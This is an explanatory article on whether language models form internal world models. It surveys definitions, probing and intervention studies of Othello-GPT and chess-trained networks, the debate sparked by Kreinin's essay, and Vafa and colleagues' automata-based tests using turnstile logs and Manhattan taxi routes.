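# Do language models have world models? Imperfect representations, compression and the limits of capability

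## What would it mean for a language model to have a world model?

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large language models. A world model is an internal representation of the state of some domain, such as the position on a chess board, and of how that state changes. The network uses this representation to produce its output. Researchers have argued for years over whether language models contain world models or produce plausible text from the statistics of word sequences alone. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes both sides. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network that learns to predict the next word accurately "is learning a world model". Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and the philosopher Jacob Browning hold that a system trained on language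 alone will never come near human intelligence. In a 2022 survey, language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether some text-only models could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) starts from the problem that the term has no precise definition. In the talk abstract *Language Models as World Models?* (2025), Jacob Andreas grants that some of the questions are terminological but considers the empirical ones more important.

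### How a language model works

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens: words, parts of words or, for a network that reads chess games, single moves. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes the plainest kind of layer, which computes

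x_j = σ(W_j x_{j−1} + b_j)

Here x_{j−1} is the vector from the previous layer, W_j is a matrix, b_j is a list of constants, and σ is a simple non-linear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers in W and b are the network's weights, or parameters, and the numbers in x are its activations. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate such layers with attention layers, where each token's vector takes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. At the end, the network uses the final vector of the last token to assign a probability to each token that might come next, as Andreas (2024) explains in the talk *Language Models as World Models*. To write text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

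Before training, the weights are random. The training program feeds the network real text and scores each prediction by −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A token with p = 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one with p = 1/100 scores about 6.6 bits. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average score, and repeats this over a vast number of tokens. It never gives the network a board, a map or a list of who is in the room.

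A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations depend on the input. The model therefore has to store general rules, such as how a knight moves, in its weights. Facts about a particular case, such as where a knight is now, have to be in the activations or the text itself.

### A turnstile

A turnstile is a very small world. Its state is whether the arm is locked or unlocked, which determines what can happen next. A log of its use contains only the tokens "coin" and "push", and a transition is the change of state that a token brings about.

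| State | "coin" | "push" |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | becomes unlocked | not valid |
| Unlocked | stays unlocked | becomes locked |

The turnstile starts out locked, but the logs list only coins and pushes, not whether the arm is locked. The log "coin, coin, push, coin" is valid, but "coin, push, push" is not, because the first push locked the arm again.

Two networks could predict equally well on the logs in their training data but work differently. One has memorised those logs and looks up what came next. There are 89 valid logs of ten tokens and 1,346,269 of thirty, so the memorised logs soon cover only a small fraction of the valid ones, and the network has no basis for predicting an unfamiliar log. The other network keeps a single bit in its activations, locked or unlocked, updates it at every token, and gives "push" a probability above zero only when the bit is unlocked. It is right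 on logs of any length. Freeborn, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls a pattern real when a finite description of it is shorter than a list of the data and supports predictions well above chance. The lock easily passes that test. Freeborn also treats understanding as a matter of degree, with pure memorisation at the bottom and most real systems in between.

Computer scientists call a machine like the turnstile a deterministic finite automaton. It has finitely many states, and the current state and the next token determine the next state. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues treat logic puzzles, street navigation and board games as such automata.

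Many texts leave the state uncertain. A player at a poker table cannot see the other hands, and neither can a network that reads only what that player sees. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, write the correct prediction for such cases as a sum over every state z that the world might be in:

p(next token | history) = Σ_z p(next token | z, history) · p(z | history)

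The last factor is a belief about the hidden state. For both the turnstile and chess, the history determines the state, so the sum reduces to a single term.

### Three uses of the term

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, a world model is a simulator that the agent consults or practises in. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a car-racing agent from three parts. One network compressed each video frame into 32 numbers. Another predicted the next compressed frame from the current one, the agent's action and a running memory. A controller with only 867 weights drove the car. The agent averaged 906 points over 100 trials when the controller received both the compressed frame and the predictor's memory, and 632 when it received only the frame. The task counts as solved at 900. Ha and Schmidhuber also trained an agent inside the predictor's simulation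 of a video game and then moved it to the real game. Because the designers built the world model into such a system, nobody has to search for it.

Other writers use the term to mean a general causal understanding of the physical world. The definitions Mitchell collects require a world model to be abstract and to preserve cause and effect, and she adds that people can use their world models to work out what would have happened if things had been different. Marcus applies a similar standard in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* when he faults language models for failing to build and maintain "dynamically updated models of the world". Companies have since applied the phrase to products. Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) describes a category of "world models" meant to simulate the physical world. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators,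 Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), a company's account of its own field, distinguishes systems that output convincing pictures from systems that output the geometry and physics behind them.

The argument over language models is mostly about something more modest, a hidden state inside a network trained only to predict sequences. No one built it in, so researchers have to establish whether it exists. From here on, "world model" means this kind of hidden state.

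### Criteria

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the most explicit definition. Let W be the world, X the input that the network reads, Z its activations at some layer and Y its output. An observation process α turns the world into input, the first part of the network, f₁, turns input into activations, and the remaining part, f₂, turns activations into output. The activations contain a world model M if there is a function φ from the world to M and a function g from the activations to M such that

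φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Simplifying the world directly gives the same result as letting the network read about the world and then decoding its activations. For the turnstile, W is the metal machine with its queue of passengers, X is the log, and M is one bit. Both φ and g have to be simple. Researchers usually restrict g to a linear function (a weighted sum of activations), because a complicated g could compute the answer by itself and would then reveal little about the network.

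Trivial cases still qualify, so Li and colleagues add two conditions. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it from the raw input, and "emergent" only if no simple function could read it from the output. The turnstile meets neither condition, because its arm is unlocked exactly when the last token was "coin", and the probability of "push" also shows whether it is unlocked. A chess position is much harder to recover from a list of moves, which makes board games better test cases. The "learned" condition also matters for real language models. Gurnee and Tegmark found that activations encode places and dates linearly, but simple counts of which words appear near each other already contain rough geography, and Li and colleagues conclude that more work would be needed to call the result a learned world model.

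A world model must also affect the output to be of much interest. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network to predict Amazon reviews one character at a time and found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Setting the neuron to zero made the network write negative reviews, and setting it to one made it write positive ones. The neuron therefore has a causal effect on the mood of the text, though it does not determine the next letter. Li and colleagues call a world model "causally complete" only if it determines the whole output, and they doubt that anyone will find one in ChatGPT. For general-purpose systems they expect at most local world models, which work only on inputs from a certain domain. They also accept approximate world models. A network may combine a world model with heuristics, which are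 local rules that give the right answer in many cases without following from the full state. They cite evidence that Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, does this.

Their definition deliberately requires only that a network represent the state, not the transitions. A network that held the turnstile's bit would satisfy the basic definition even if nobody could show how it updates the bit.

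Andreas ranks world models on a scale instead of setting a threshold, using models of the solar system as examples. A printed map shows which planet is largest or nearest the sun, but not where the planets will be next month. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, shows where they will be, but its gears fix the orbits, so it can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places. A full gravitational simulation can show that too, but takes far more computation and set-up. Mitchell, summarising a blog post in which Andreas sets out the same scale, puts a lookup table at the bottom, if it counts as a model at all. Andreas judges a model by which questions people can answer with it and how much work they have to do outside it to get the answers. In 2024 he placed language models between the map and the orrery. Mitchell likewise knew of little evidence that they run detailed causal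 simulations. Newer systems have since replaced the ones they were judging.

### Behaviour, probes and interventions

The simplest way to look for a world model is to examine the network's output. If it assigns a high probability to "push" after "coin, push", it has no accurate model of the turnstile, or at least none that governs its output in that case. Correct output is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of move sequences, and that hardly anyone would say it had a model of the game. Correct output on sequences the network cannot have stored is stronger evidence, but it still doesn't show what the network computes. Errors are ambiguous too, because a network with a local or approximate model will also make some.

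Researchers therefore look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a fact from the activations while the language model's weights stay frozen. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix W and picks the class with the highest score, argmax(Wx). A non-linear probe adds another layer in between. Andreas and his colleagues used linear probes on fairly small language models that read instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids. The text gives the starting contents of each beaker and then only the operations, so the final contents have to be worked out. The probe recovered the full state of a beaker about 75% of the time, compared with 63% for a baseline that assumes nothing changes. In text adventure games the probe reached 95 to 97%. A probe on an untrained network with random weights also beat chance, though on the beakers it did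 no better than the simple baselines.

Probe results also depend on the choice of probe. Kamel and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on two million synthetic poker hands and probed it for the rank of a hand, such as a pair. A linear probe identified the rank correctly about 80% of the time, and a two-layer probe about 98%. They take this as evidence that the model represents the hand internally. But the signal was strongest in the early layers, close to where the cards enter the network, and a two-layer probe may be able to do some of the sorting into pairs and triples itself.

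Even a perfect probe can find information that the model does not use. Suppose one part of the activations encodes the state of the world, but the rest of the network uses only the other part. The probe will find the state, but the state will not affect the output. Li and colleagues warn that this is a practical danger, because some of the many linear functions of a large activation vector will match a simple fact about the world by chance. A probe can also miss information that is there, because the network may encode it non-linearly or, as Andreas suggests, may divide up relations differently from the researcher who labelled the data.

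Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing its activations to encode a different fact and checking whether the output changes to match. Andreas describes an experiment with two stories about beakers, one ending with the first beaker empty and the other with the second empty. His group combined the activations for the empty beaker from each story, so that the result matched neither text. The network then mostly produced instructions that made sense if both beakers were empty. In another experiment, the group subtracted the encoding of "CEO of Google" from the activations for Sundar Pichai's name and added an encoding for Apple, and the network wrote about Pichai at Apple.

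Such interventions provide the strongest available evidence that a network uses a representation, but they have limits. The edit to Pichai's name did not change the representation of Google, so Andreas expects that the model would still give the old answer if asked who runs Google. Some edits also affect unrelated facts. One that made a fork a tool for chopping wood also raised the probability of facts that are merely associated with trees. A successful intervention therefore shows that the network uses the fact in the cases tested, but does not show whether its facts form one coherent model. A failed intervention proves little, since a transformer may read and write the same information at several layers when the researcher has changed only one.

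### Kreinin's essay and the reply

In *LLMs aren't world models* (August 2025), the programmer Yossi Kreinin argued that language models model text, and that "they don't learn a world model except by accident". His evidence was a set of conversations with chatbots. One lost track of the chess board by the ninth move after he played weak, unusual moves. Another said that the "Normal" blending mode of an image editor uses no mathematical formula, although software has to compute a mixture whenever the upper layer is partly transparent. A third insisted that a planned change to the Python language could let ordinary programs corrupt memory, and cited bug reports as proof, although their being filed as bugs suggests the opposite. A chatbot can often explain a concept that it fails to apply, and Kreinin takes this as a sign that it has learned to talk about the concept without understanding it.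 He grants that models learn some facts about the world, since even the vectors for single words capture gender. But he argues that training a network to predict text does little to make it build a world model, so nobody can count on finding one in any broad set of circumstances.

This is weak evidence about mechanisms. The essay does not identify the models it quotes. In its Hacker News discussion, one reader put the blending question to ChatGPT and got a reasonable answer, while another found that the smaller of two Gemini models failed it and the larger succeeded. All of these are single trials on systems available in August 2025, and they show only how the models behaved.

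A Hacker News user called libraryofbabel sharpened the issue in a reply that urged Kreinin to engage with research on the insides of networks. The user argued that language models do have world models, imperfect ones, as humans do. They are imperfect, in the user's view, because developers train the networks as generalists and because the networks must compress everything they represent into too few weights. The user argued that this implies no natural limit to what the networks can do. In support, the user cited the gold-medal scores that language models had just achieved on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and reinforcement learning, a further stage of training that scores a model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely. The user conceded that such training is expensive, so most of a network's world models will never receive it and will stay full of gaps, and that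 a network with fixed weights cannot learn on the job.

Kreinin answered that he had never denied that language models learn about the world. He said they are "not compelled by their training objective" to do so, and he thought "happy accidents" was the best description of the cases where they do. Kreinin and his critic disagree less than the essay's title suggests. His accidents are close to what Li and colleagues call emergent, meaning a model that the network forms without the task supplying it. The two differ mainly over how often this happens and how far one can rely on it.

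They also disagree about how good a model must be to count. In the same discussion, Kreinin said that a network that falls short of roughly 100% legal chess moves has not learned what chess is. This standard requires a sound model, one that never produces an invalid continuation of a valid sequence. Another user, rpdillon, objected that experienced amateurs also make illegal moves, perhaps two in a thousand, and plainly have some model of the game. The definition by Li and colleagues allows approximation, so by that definition rpdillon is right, and a network that makes an illegal move may still have a model, though a flawed one.

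Some of the reply's three claims can be true while others are false. A network might hold faulty models only because training on prediction doesn't reward better ones, even though its weights have plenty of room for them. Compression would then be the wrong explanation. Or compression might be the right explanation and there might still be a limit, if some tasks require a sound model that no practical number of weights can hold.

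## What do networks trained only on game moves represent?

Board games suit this question because a program can compute the exact position after any list of moves. Researchers can train a small network from scratch on move lists alone, without giving it the rules or the board positions, and then compare its activations with the true position. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which used Othello. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who all worked on that experiment, proposed their definition of a world model three years later.

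### Othello-GPT

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. In the notation used here, letters name the rows and numbers the columns, so C4 lies directly below B4. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of enemy discs, in any direction, between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player who has no such move misses a turn, and the player with more discs at the end wins. The list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, but working out who holds them takes some computation because a disc can change colour many times.

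Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million weights. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The vectors for these tokens start out random, so the network begins with no information that C4 and B4 are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on four fifths of a collection of about 140,000 championship games.

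They then gave each copy the beginnings of unfamiliar games and checked whether its top choice for the next move was legal. The copy trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the championship copy 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on 20 million games from which they had removed one of Black's four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. The move lists in the test were new, though some positions may have been familiar, since different move lists can lead to the same board.

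The group next looked for a representation of the board by training probes on each layer to classify every square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% error rate of a linear probe on an untrained network. Non-linear probes with two layers were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the seventh layer, but never on fewer than 25.4% when applied to the untrained network. Most of the information therefore came from training and not from the probe's own calculations. For the copy trained on championship games, which had far less data, the best error rate was 9.4%.

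Finally, the group tested whether the network used this board. They left the list of moves unchanged and edited the activations so that one disc appeared to have the other colour. The edit repeats a small step,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where x is the activation vector, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. Training a probe adjusts the probe to fit the activations, whereas this procedure adjusts the activations to fit the probe. The group edited the vector for the latest move from the fourth layer onwards, and had to repeat the edit at each later layer because information about the old board kept flowing in from earlier moves. In one example the network restored the disc's true colour in the layer after the first edit, and stopped doing so only after further edits.

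For an altered board with N legal moves, the group compared those moves with the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its unedited predictions. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are more telling because the training data could not have contained such boards, so the network cannot have been recalling what usually follows them.

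### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe can read the board from the same network. Li and colleagues had concluded that the encoding was essentially non-linear because their linear probes failed. Nanda and colleagues changed only the labels, replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. The accuracy of the best linear probe rose from 75% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% of the non-linear probe with the old labels.

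A linear probe cannot work out a disc's colour from whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, so the probe would have to compute an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, and no weighted sum can do that. A linear probe for colour can still distinguish empty squares from occupied ones. Slightly more than half of the squares in the data are empty, so a probe that did this perfectly and then guessed the colours would score about 76%, close to what the linear probes achieved.

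Coding discs as "mine" and "yours" also suits the game, because the rules are the same for both colours and the network can use one set of calculations on every turn. Nanda and colleagues found further signs of this coding in the attention layers, where some parts take in information only from the current player's moves and others only from the opponent's. Their interventions were also simpler. Adding one vector to the activations at each layer flipped a disc, with 0.10 errors per position, and adding a different vector erased a disc, with 0.02 errors per position.

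A probe can therefore fail because of the labels the researcher chose, not because of the network. This affects any definition that requires a simple decoding function, because whether a representation is simple can depend on how the world is described. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravitational force. It might represent the square of the distance between two bodies, since Newton's law uses that quantity, and a researcher looking for the distance itself would call the representation non-linear. In Othello, the interventions make it unlikely that the new labels fit by chance.

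In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven other language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and that their board features were highly similar. The results were much weaker for networks trained on human games. This left open whether a network represents the board accurately only if it trains on millions of artificial games.

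### Chess

The idea of using a board game as a test came from chess. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained a 12-layer network with the same design as the smallest GPT-2 on up to 200,000 human games. They wrote each move as two tokens, the starting square and the ending square, so "f1 b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. This notation let them test the network without a probe, by giving it a game and only the starting square of the next move, then checking which ending square it predicted. If the piece on f1 is a bishop blocked by a pawn on g2, predicting g2 suggests that the network has lost track of the pawn, while predicting g1 suggests that it has lost track of what kind of piece is moving.

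The test used 1,000 positions between 51 and 100 moves into games, none of them reached by the same moves in the training data. When the prompt named the piece the player had moved, the network chose a legal ending square 74.0% of the time after training on 15,000 games, 92.9% after 50,000 and 97.7% after 200,000. The last figure fell to 91.9% when the prompt named a different piece that could legally move. The training games contain moves that people thought worth playing, and the other piece may have had no such move. Toshniwal and colleagues also trained a version on text that occasionally named the type of piece being moved, so that they could ask it where a knight or a rook stood. It gave a correct square at least 99.6% of the time. They did not examine the activations, so these results are evidence only about behaviour.

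In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, written in ordinary chess notation and read one character at a time. The networks played against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, which Karvonen puts at roughly 1300 Elo, a rating of playing strength computed from results. His linear probes, applied to the networks' internal activations, sorted every square into 13 classes, one for an empty square and one for each type of piece on each side, with the sides again labelled "mine" and "yours".

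| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 25 million | 50 million |
| Layers | 8 | 16 |
| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Score against Stockfish level 0 (a draw counts half) | 46% | 64% |
| Squares a linear probe classified correctly | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| The same for an untrained network | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Moves legal on a board with one piece removed, activations unedited | 41.0% | 40.5% |
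| The same, with the piece also removed from the activations | 90.4% | 92.0% |

The networks were not replaying stored games. In a sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn. So networks don't need artificial data to represent the board accurately, at least when there are enough human games.

The last two rows of the table report the intervention. Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the activations and had the network predict a move again from the same list of moves. The edit did more than discourage the network from moving that piece. The edited networks sometimes moved another piece onto the emptied square, which was legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. However, the edit also blurred the positions of other pawns, and later work has questioned whether chess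 probes identify anything that the network uses.

The moves in human games also depend on the players' skill. A linear probe on the larger network could tell players rated below 1550 from players above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Karvonen then averaged the activations over games between strong players, subtracted the average for weak players, and used the difference as a "skill vector". In games that began with 20 random moves, the larger network scored 16.7% against Stockfish, but adding the vector raised this to 43.2%. He argues that random moves look like weak play, and that a network trained to predict the next move continues in the same style. The skill probe classed 99.4% of such games as low-skill. A network's play can therefore understate what it has learned, because its training rewards likely moves whether or not they are good.

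The evidence from games with hidden information is thinner. In poker, Kamel and colleagues probed their network for a player's chance of winning, and the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated odds. They made no interventions, so it is unclear whether the network uses any such estimate. More recent work on chess has partly moved away from networks trained only on moves. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark, trains networks to output the complete game state after every move. It can show how well different network designs track a position when they are trained to do so, but not whether a network trained only to predict moves also tracks it.

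### A board assembled from local rules

Probes and interventions show that Othello-GPT encodes a board and uses it, but not how it computes the board. Othello-GPT has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it cannot start from the opening position and update it one move at a time, as a person would. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues examined individual neurons and found many separate rules, each tied to a small part of the board (*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, 2024, an interim report on the forum LessWrong). Their best guess was that the network uses only such rules, though they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

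One neuron in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who has just moved if the move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. A4 is on the edge of the board, and the other three squares run down the column from it. The neuron does this whatever the colour of the pieces on B4 and C4.

| | B4 | C4 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, before the move | white | white | black |
| Game 1, after the move | black | black | black |
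| Game 2, before the move | white | white | white |
| Game 2, after the move | white | white | white |
| What the rule marks in both games | black | black | black |

In the first game, the new disc traps B4 and C4 against the black disc on D4, so they flip and the rule is right. In the second game, the white discs continue down to E4 and the square below is empty, so nothing in the column flips. The move is legal only because it traps a white disc on A5 against a black one on A6. The rule is now wrong about all three squares, and other parts of the network have to correct it. Lin and colleagues found that when the rule is wrong, the network usually still reaches the right colours but takes more layers to do so. The rule also applies only to this column, so the network must have learned separately whatever it does after a move to A5.

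They found similar specialisation in how the network gets from the state of the board to the legal moves. A move in Othello is legal if at least one suitable line of discs leads away from the square, and there are 1,036 such patterns across the board. For about three quarters of them, a neuron in the later layers detected, almost without error, either the pattern itself or a small group of patterns that make the same move legal. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which helps predict legal moves because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves.

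Nanda and colleagues had already noticed a sign that the network uses shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, it often represented the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game few squares are empty, and many of those are legal moves, so the network may not need the whole position to find them. Yet editing its representation of the board in these late positions still changed the predicted moves as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

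Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how much of the network such rules explain. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a flowchart that predicts the neuron's activation from at most four successive questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, one of the two layers most involved in choosing legal moves, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then replaced these rule-like neurons, across several layers, with the output of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy fell sharply when the neurons were removed instead.

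A more specific test gave a weaker result. For each square, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons whose trees matched one particular pattern that makes a move there legal. With the squares around the centre excluded, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern was present, compared with 8% where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore do what their trees describe, but in about two thirds of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. They also cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board, which they do not count as local rules. Karvonen and Rager worked on both this study and the earlier report, so the two are not fully independent.

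The local-rules account is thus well supported for the step from board to legal moves, but less so for how the network works out the colours of the discs. For the colours, the evidence consists of individual examples, such as the A4 rule, and readings that swing back and forth between layers, and Singh and colleagues describe the early layers as building a more distributed representation.

Local rules that are only usually right should produce some errors. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. This total rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The earlier figure of 0.01% counted only the network's first choice. Sampling moves from the network's probabilities would produce illegal moves far more often, especially near the end, where the probes also read the board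 less accurately. The late rise fits Lin and colleagues' suggestion that errors might come from rare situations that the learned rules handle badly, but nobody has traced the errors to particular rules.

Cao and colleagues also fed the network games that contained illegal moves. Linear probes could distinguish these from legal moves, and could tell apart three kinds of illegal move: moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal only for the other player. An unsupervised detector, based only on how far the activations shifted from one move to the next, did much worse. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The activations therefore carry information about the rules as well as the position. But the group did not intervene on this information, so their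 results do not show whether the network uses it or whether local rules produce it.

### Does such a board count as a world model?

Othello-GPT does represent the board by the criteria of recovery and causal effect, since neither depends on how the network computes it. The criteria still exclude networks that hold a map but make little use of it, whereas Othello-GPT uses its board. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose models a random walk through an unfamiliar grid and then asked about positions on it. Probes recovered the grid equally well whether or not the prompt included worked examples from other grids. With the examples, however, the models answered better, and removing the grid from their activations did more damage.

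Readers of the LessWrong report argued that even an ideal solution might look like a mass of small local checks, because a transformer works in a fixed number of parallel steps and cannot feed a finished board back into its early layers. A compiled program looks similar to someone who sees only the processor's operations. One commenter proposed testing whether a short recipe could generate all the local rules, in which case they would amount to an algorithm carried out in parallel. Nobody has found such a recipe for Othello-GPT, and the A4 rule, which ignores colour, does not look like the product of one. The forum post *The Heuristics Hypothesis* goes further and suggests that neural networks in general are collections of heuristics and generalise by combining them in new ways, which would make the contrast between heuristics and world models a false one.

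The case against is that people want a world model to work in unfamiliar situations. Someone who understands Othello knows one rule about trapped lines and can apply it anywhere, including on a larger board or in a position no one has ever seen. Othello-GPT has learned parts of that rule separately for different squares, and each part is reliable only as far as the training games have tested it and other parts correct it. Even after 20 million games, the network sometimes chooses an illegal move, which a short program would never do, because its rules only approximate the real ones. There could be many such gaps even if readings on ordinary games are accurate.

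The two sides are mostly talking about different things. Othello-GPT's activations represent the state of the game, and the results of the interventions on impossible boards are hard to explain otherwise. The critics find no general rule for how the state changes, and on present evidence they are right that much of the network relies on approximations instead. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition requires only a representation of the state, so Othello-GPT has a world model in their sense, though not a sound one.

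Othello-GPT also complicates the usual explanation for such flaws, which is that the network has too little capacity. It was trained on only one game, and Lin and colleagues considered its 25 million weights far too many for the task, enough to store many separate rules. They suggested that a smaller network might be forced to find something more general. If so, Othello-GPT relies on local rules because it has too much capacity.

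## How can one tell whether a learned model is right everywhere?

A network can choose legal moves almost all the time without tracking the state of a game. Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect Four in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full. Any column with room left is a legal choice, and the state is the number of discs in each column. A program that gives every column a probability of 1/7 on every turn has no information about the board, but on a grid with 1,000 rows its choice is legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

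Vafa and colleagues prove that if a network accepts exactly the valid next tokens after every valid sequence, it has recovered the whole world model. But a network that is nearly perfect at this may still be far from recovering the world model, because two different board positions can allow the same moves for many turns. In one of their examples, the shortest continuation that is legal on one board but not on the other has four moves, so a test that checks only the next move can't reveal that a network confuses the two.

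### Two tests from automata theory

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, implies that if an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two of its states, some continuation is valid from one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from it. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are valid after one but not the other.

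The scores compare two sets of continuations. The true boundary contains the shortest continuations that are valid from the first state but not from the second, and the network's boundary contains the shortest ones that the network accepts after the first sequence but not after the second. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the network's boundary that is valid from the first state but not from the second. In the compression test, the true boundary is empty, so precision is 1 if the network's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise.

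The turnstile is small enough to work this out by hand. A good predictor keeps one bit, locked or unlocked. A faulty predictor counts unused coins, adding one for each coin and subtracting one for each push. It allows a push whenever the count is above zero, although on a real turnstile a second coin doesn't allow a second push. Suppose both predictors always give "coin" the higher probability. Their top prediction is then always valid, since a passenger can always insert a coin, and both score 100% on next-token validity.

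| Log | True state | Count kept by the faulty predictor | Pushes in a row that are valid next | Pushes in a row that the faulty predictor allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin, push, coin | unlocked | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| coin, coin, coin | unlocked | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| coin, coin, push | locked | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two logs lead to the same state. The good predictor allows the same continuations after both, so its compression precision is 1. The faulty predictor allows "push, push" after three coins but not after "coin, push, coin", so its precision is 0. It predicts the next token correctly after both logs, and the error appears only at the second push.

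The first and third logs lead to different states. The true boundary contains only "push", because a coin would unlock both turnstiles and make them identical from then on. The good predictor allows "push" after the first log but not after the third, so its recall is 1. The faulty predictor has a count of 1 in both cases and makes the same predictions for both, so its recall is 0.

Real networks give every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues chose a threshold of 1% and counted any token above it as accepted. They also could not list every continuation, so for the compression test they sampled 30 from the network after one sequence and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. The pair failed if the network rejected any of them.

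### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example lists the origin, the destination and then the turns as compass directions, such as N or SW. The first training set contains shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. The second contains shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, to imitate traffic, and the third contains random walks. They tested the networks on origin-destination pairs that did not occur in training.

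| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rides | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Weights | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Intersections a linear probe identified correctly | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
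| Valid rides without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid rides with 1% random detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid rides with 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid rides with 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their top predictions for the next turn were legal, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. But the two networks trained on purposeful routes scored poorly on compression and distinction, and they also did poorly when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of their turns with other legal ones. Replacing one turn in ten made almost every ride fail. A shortest route never includes a wrong turn, so these networks' training data contained few examples of how to continue after one.

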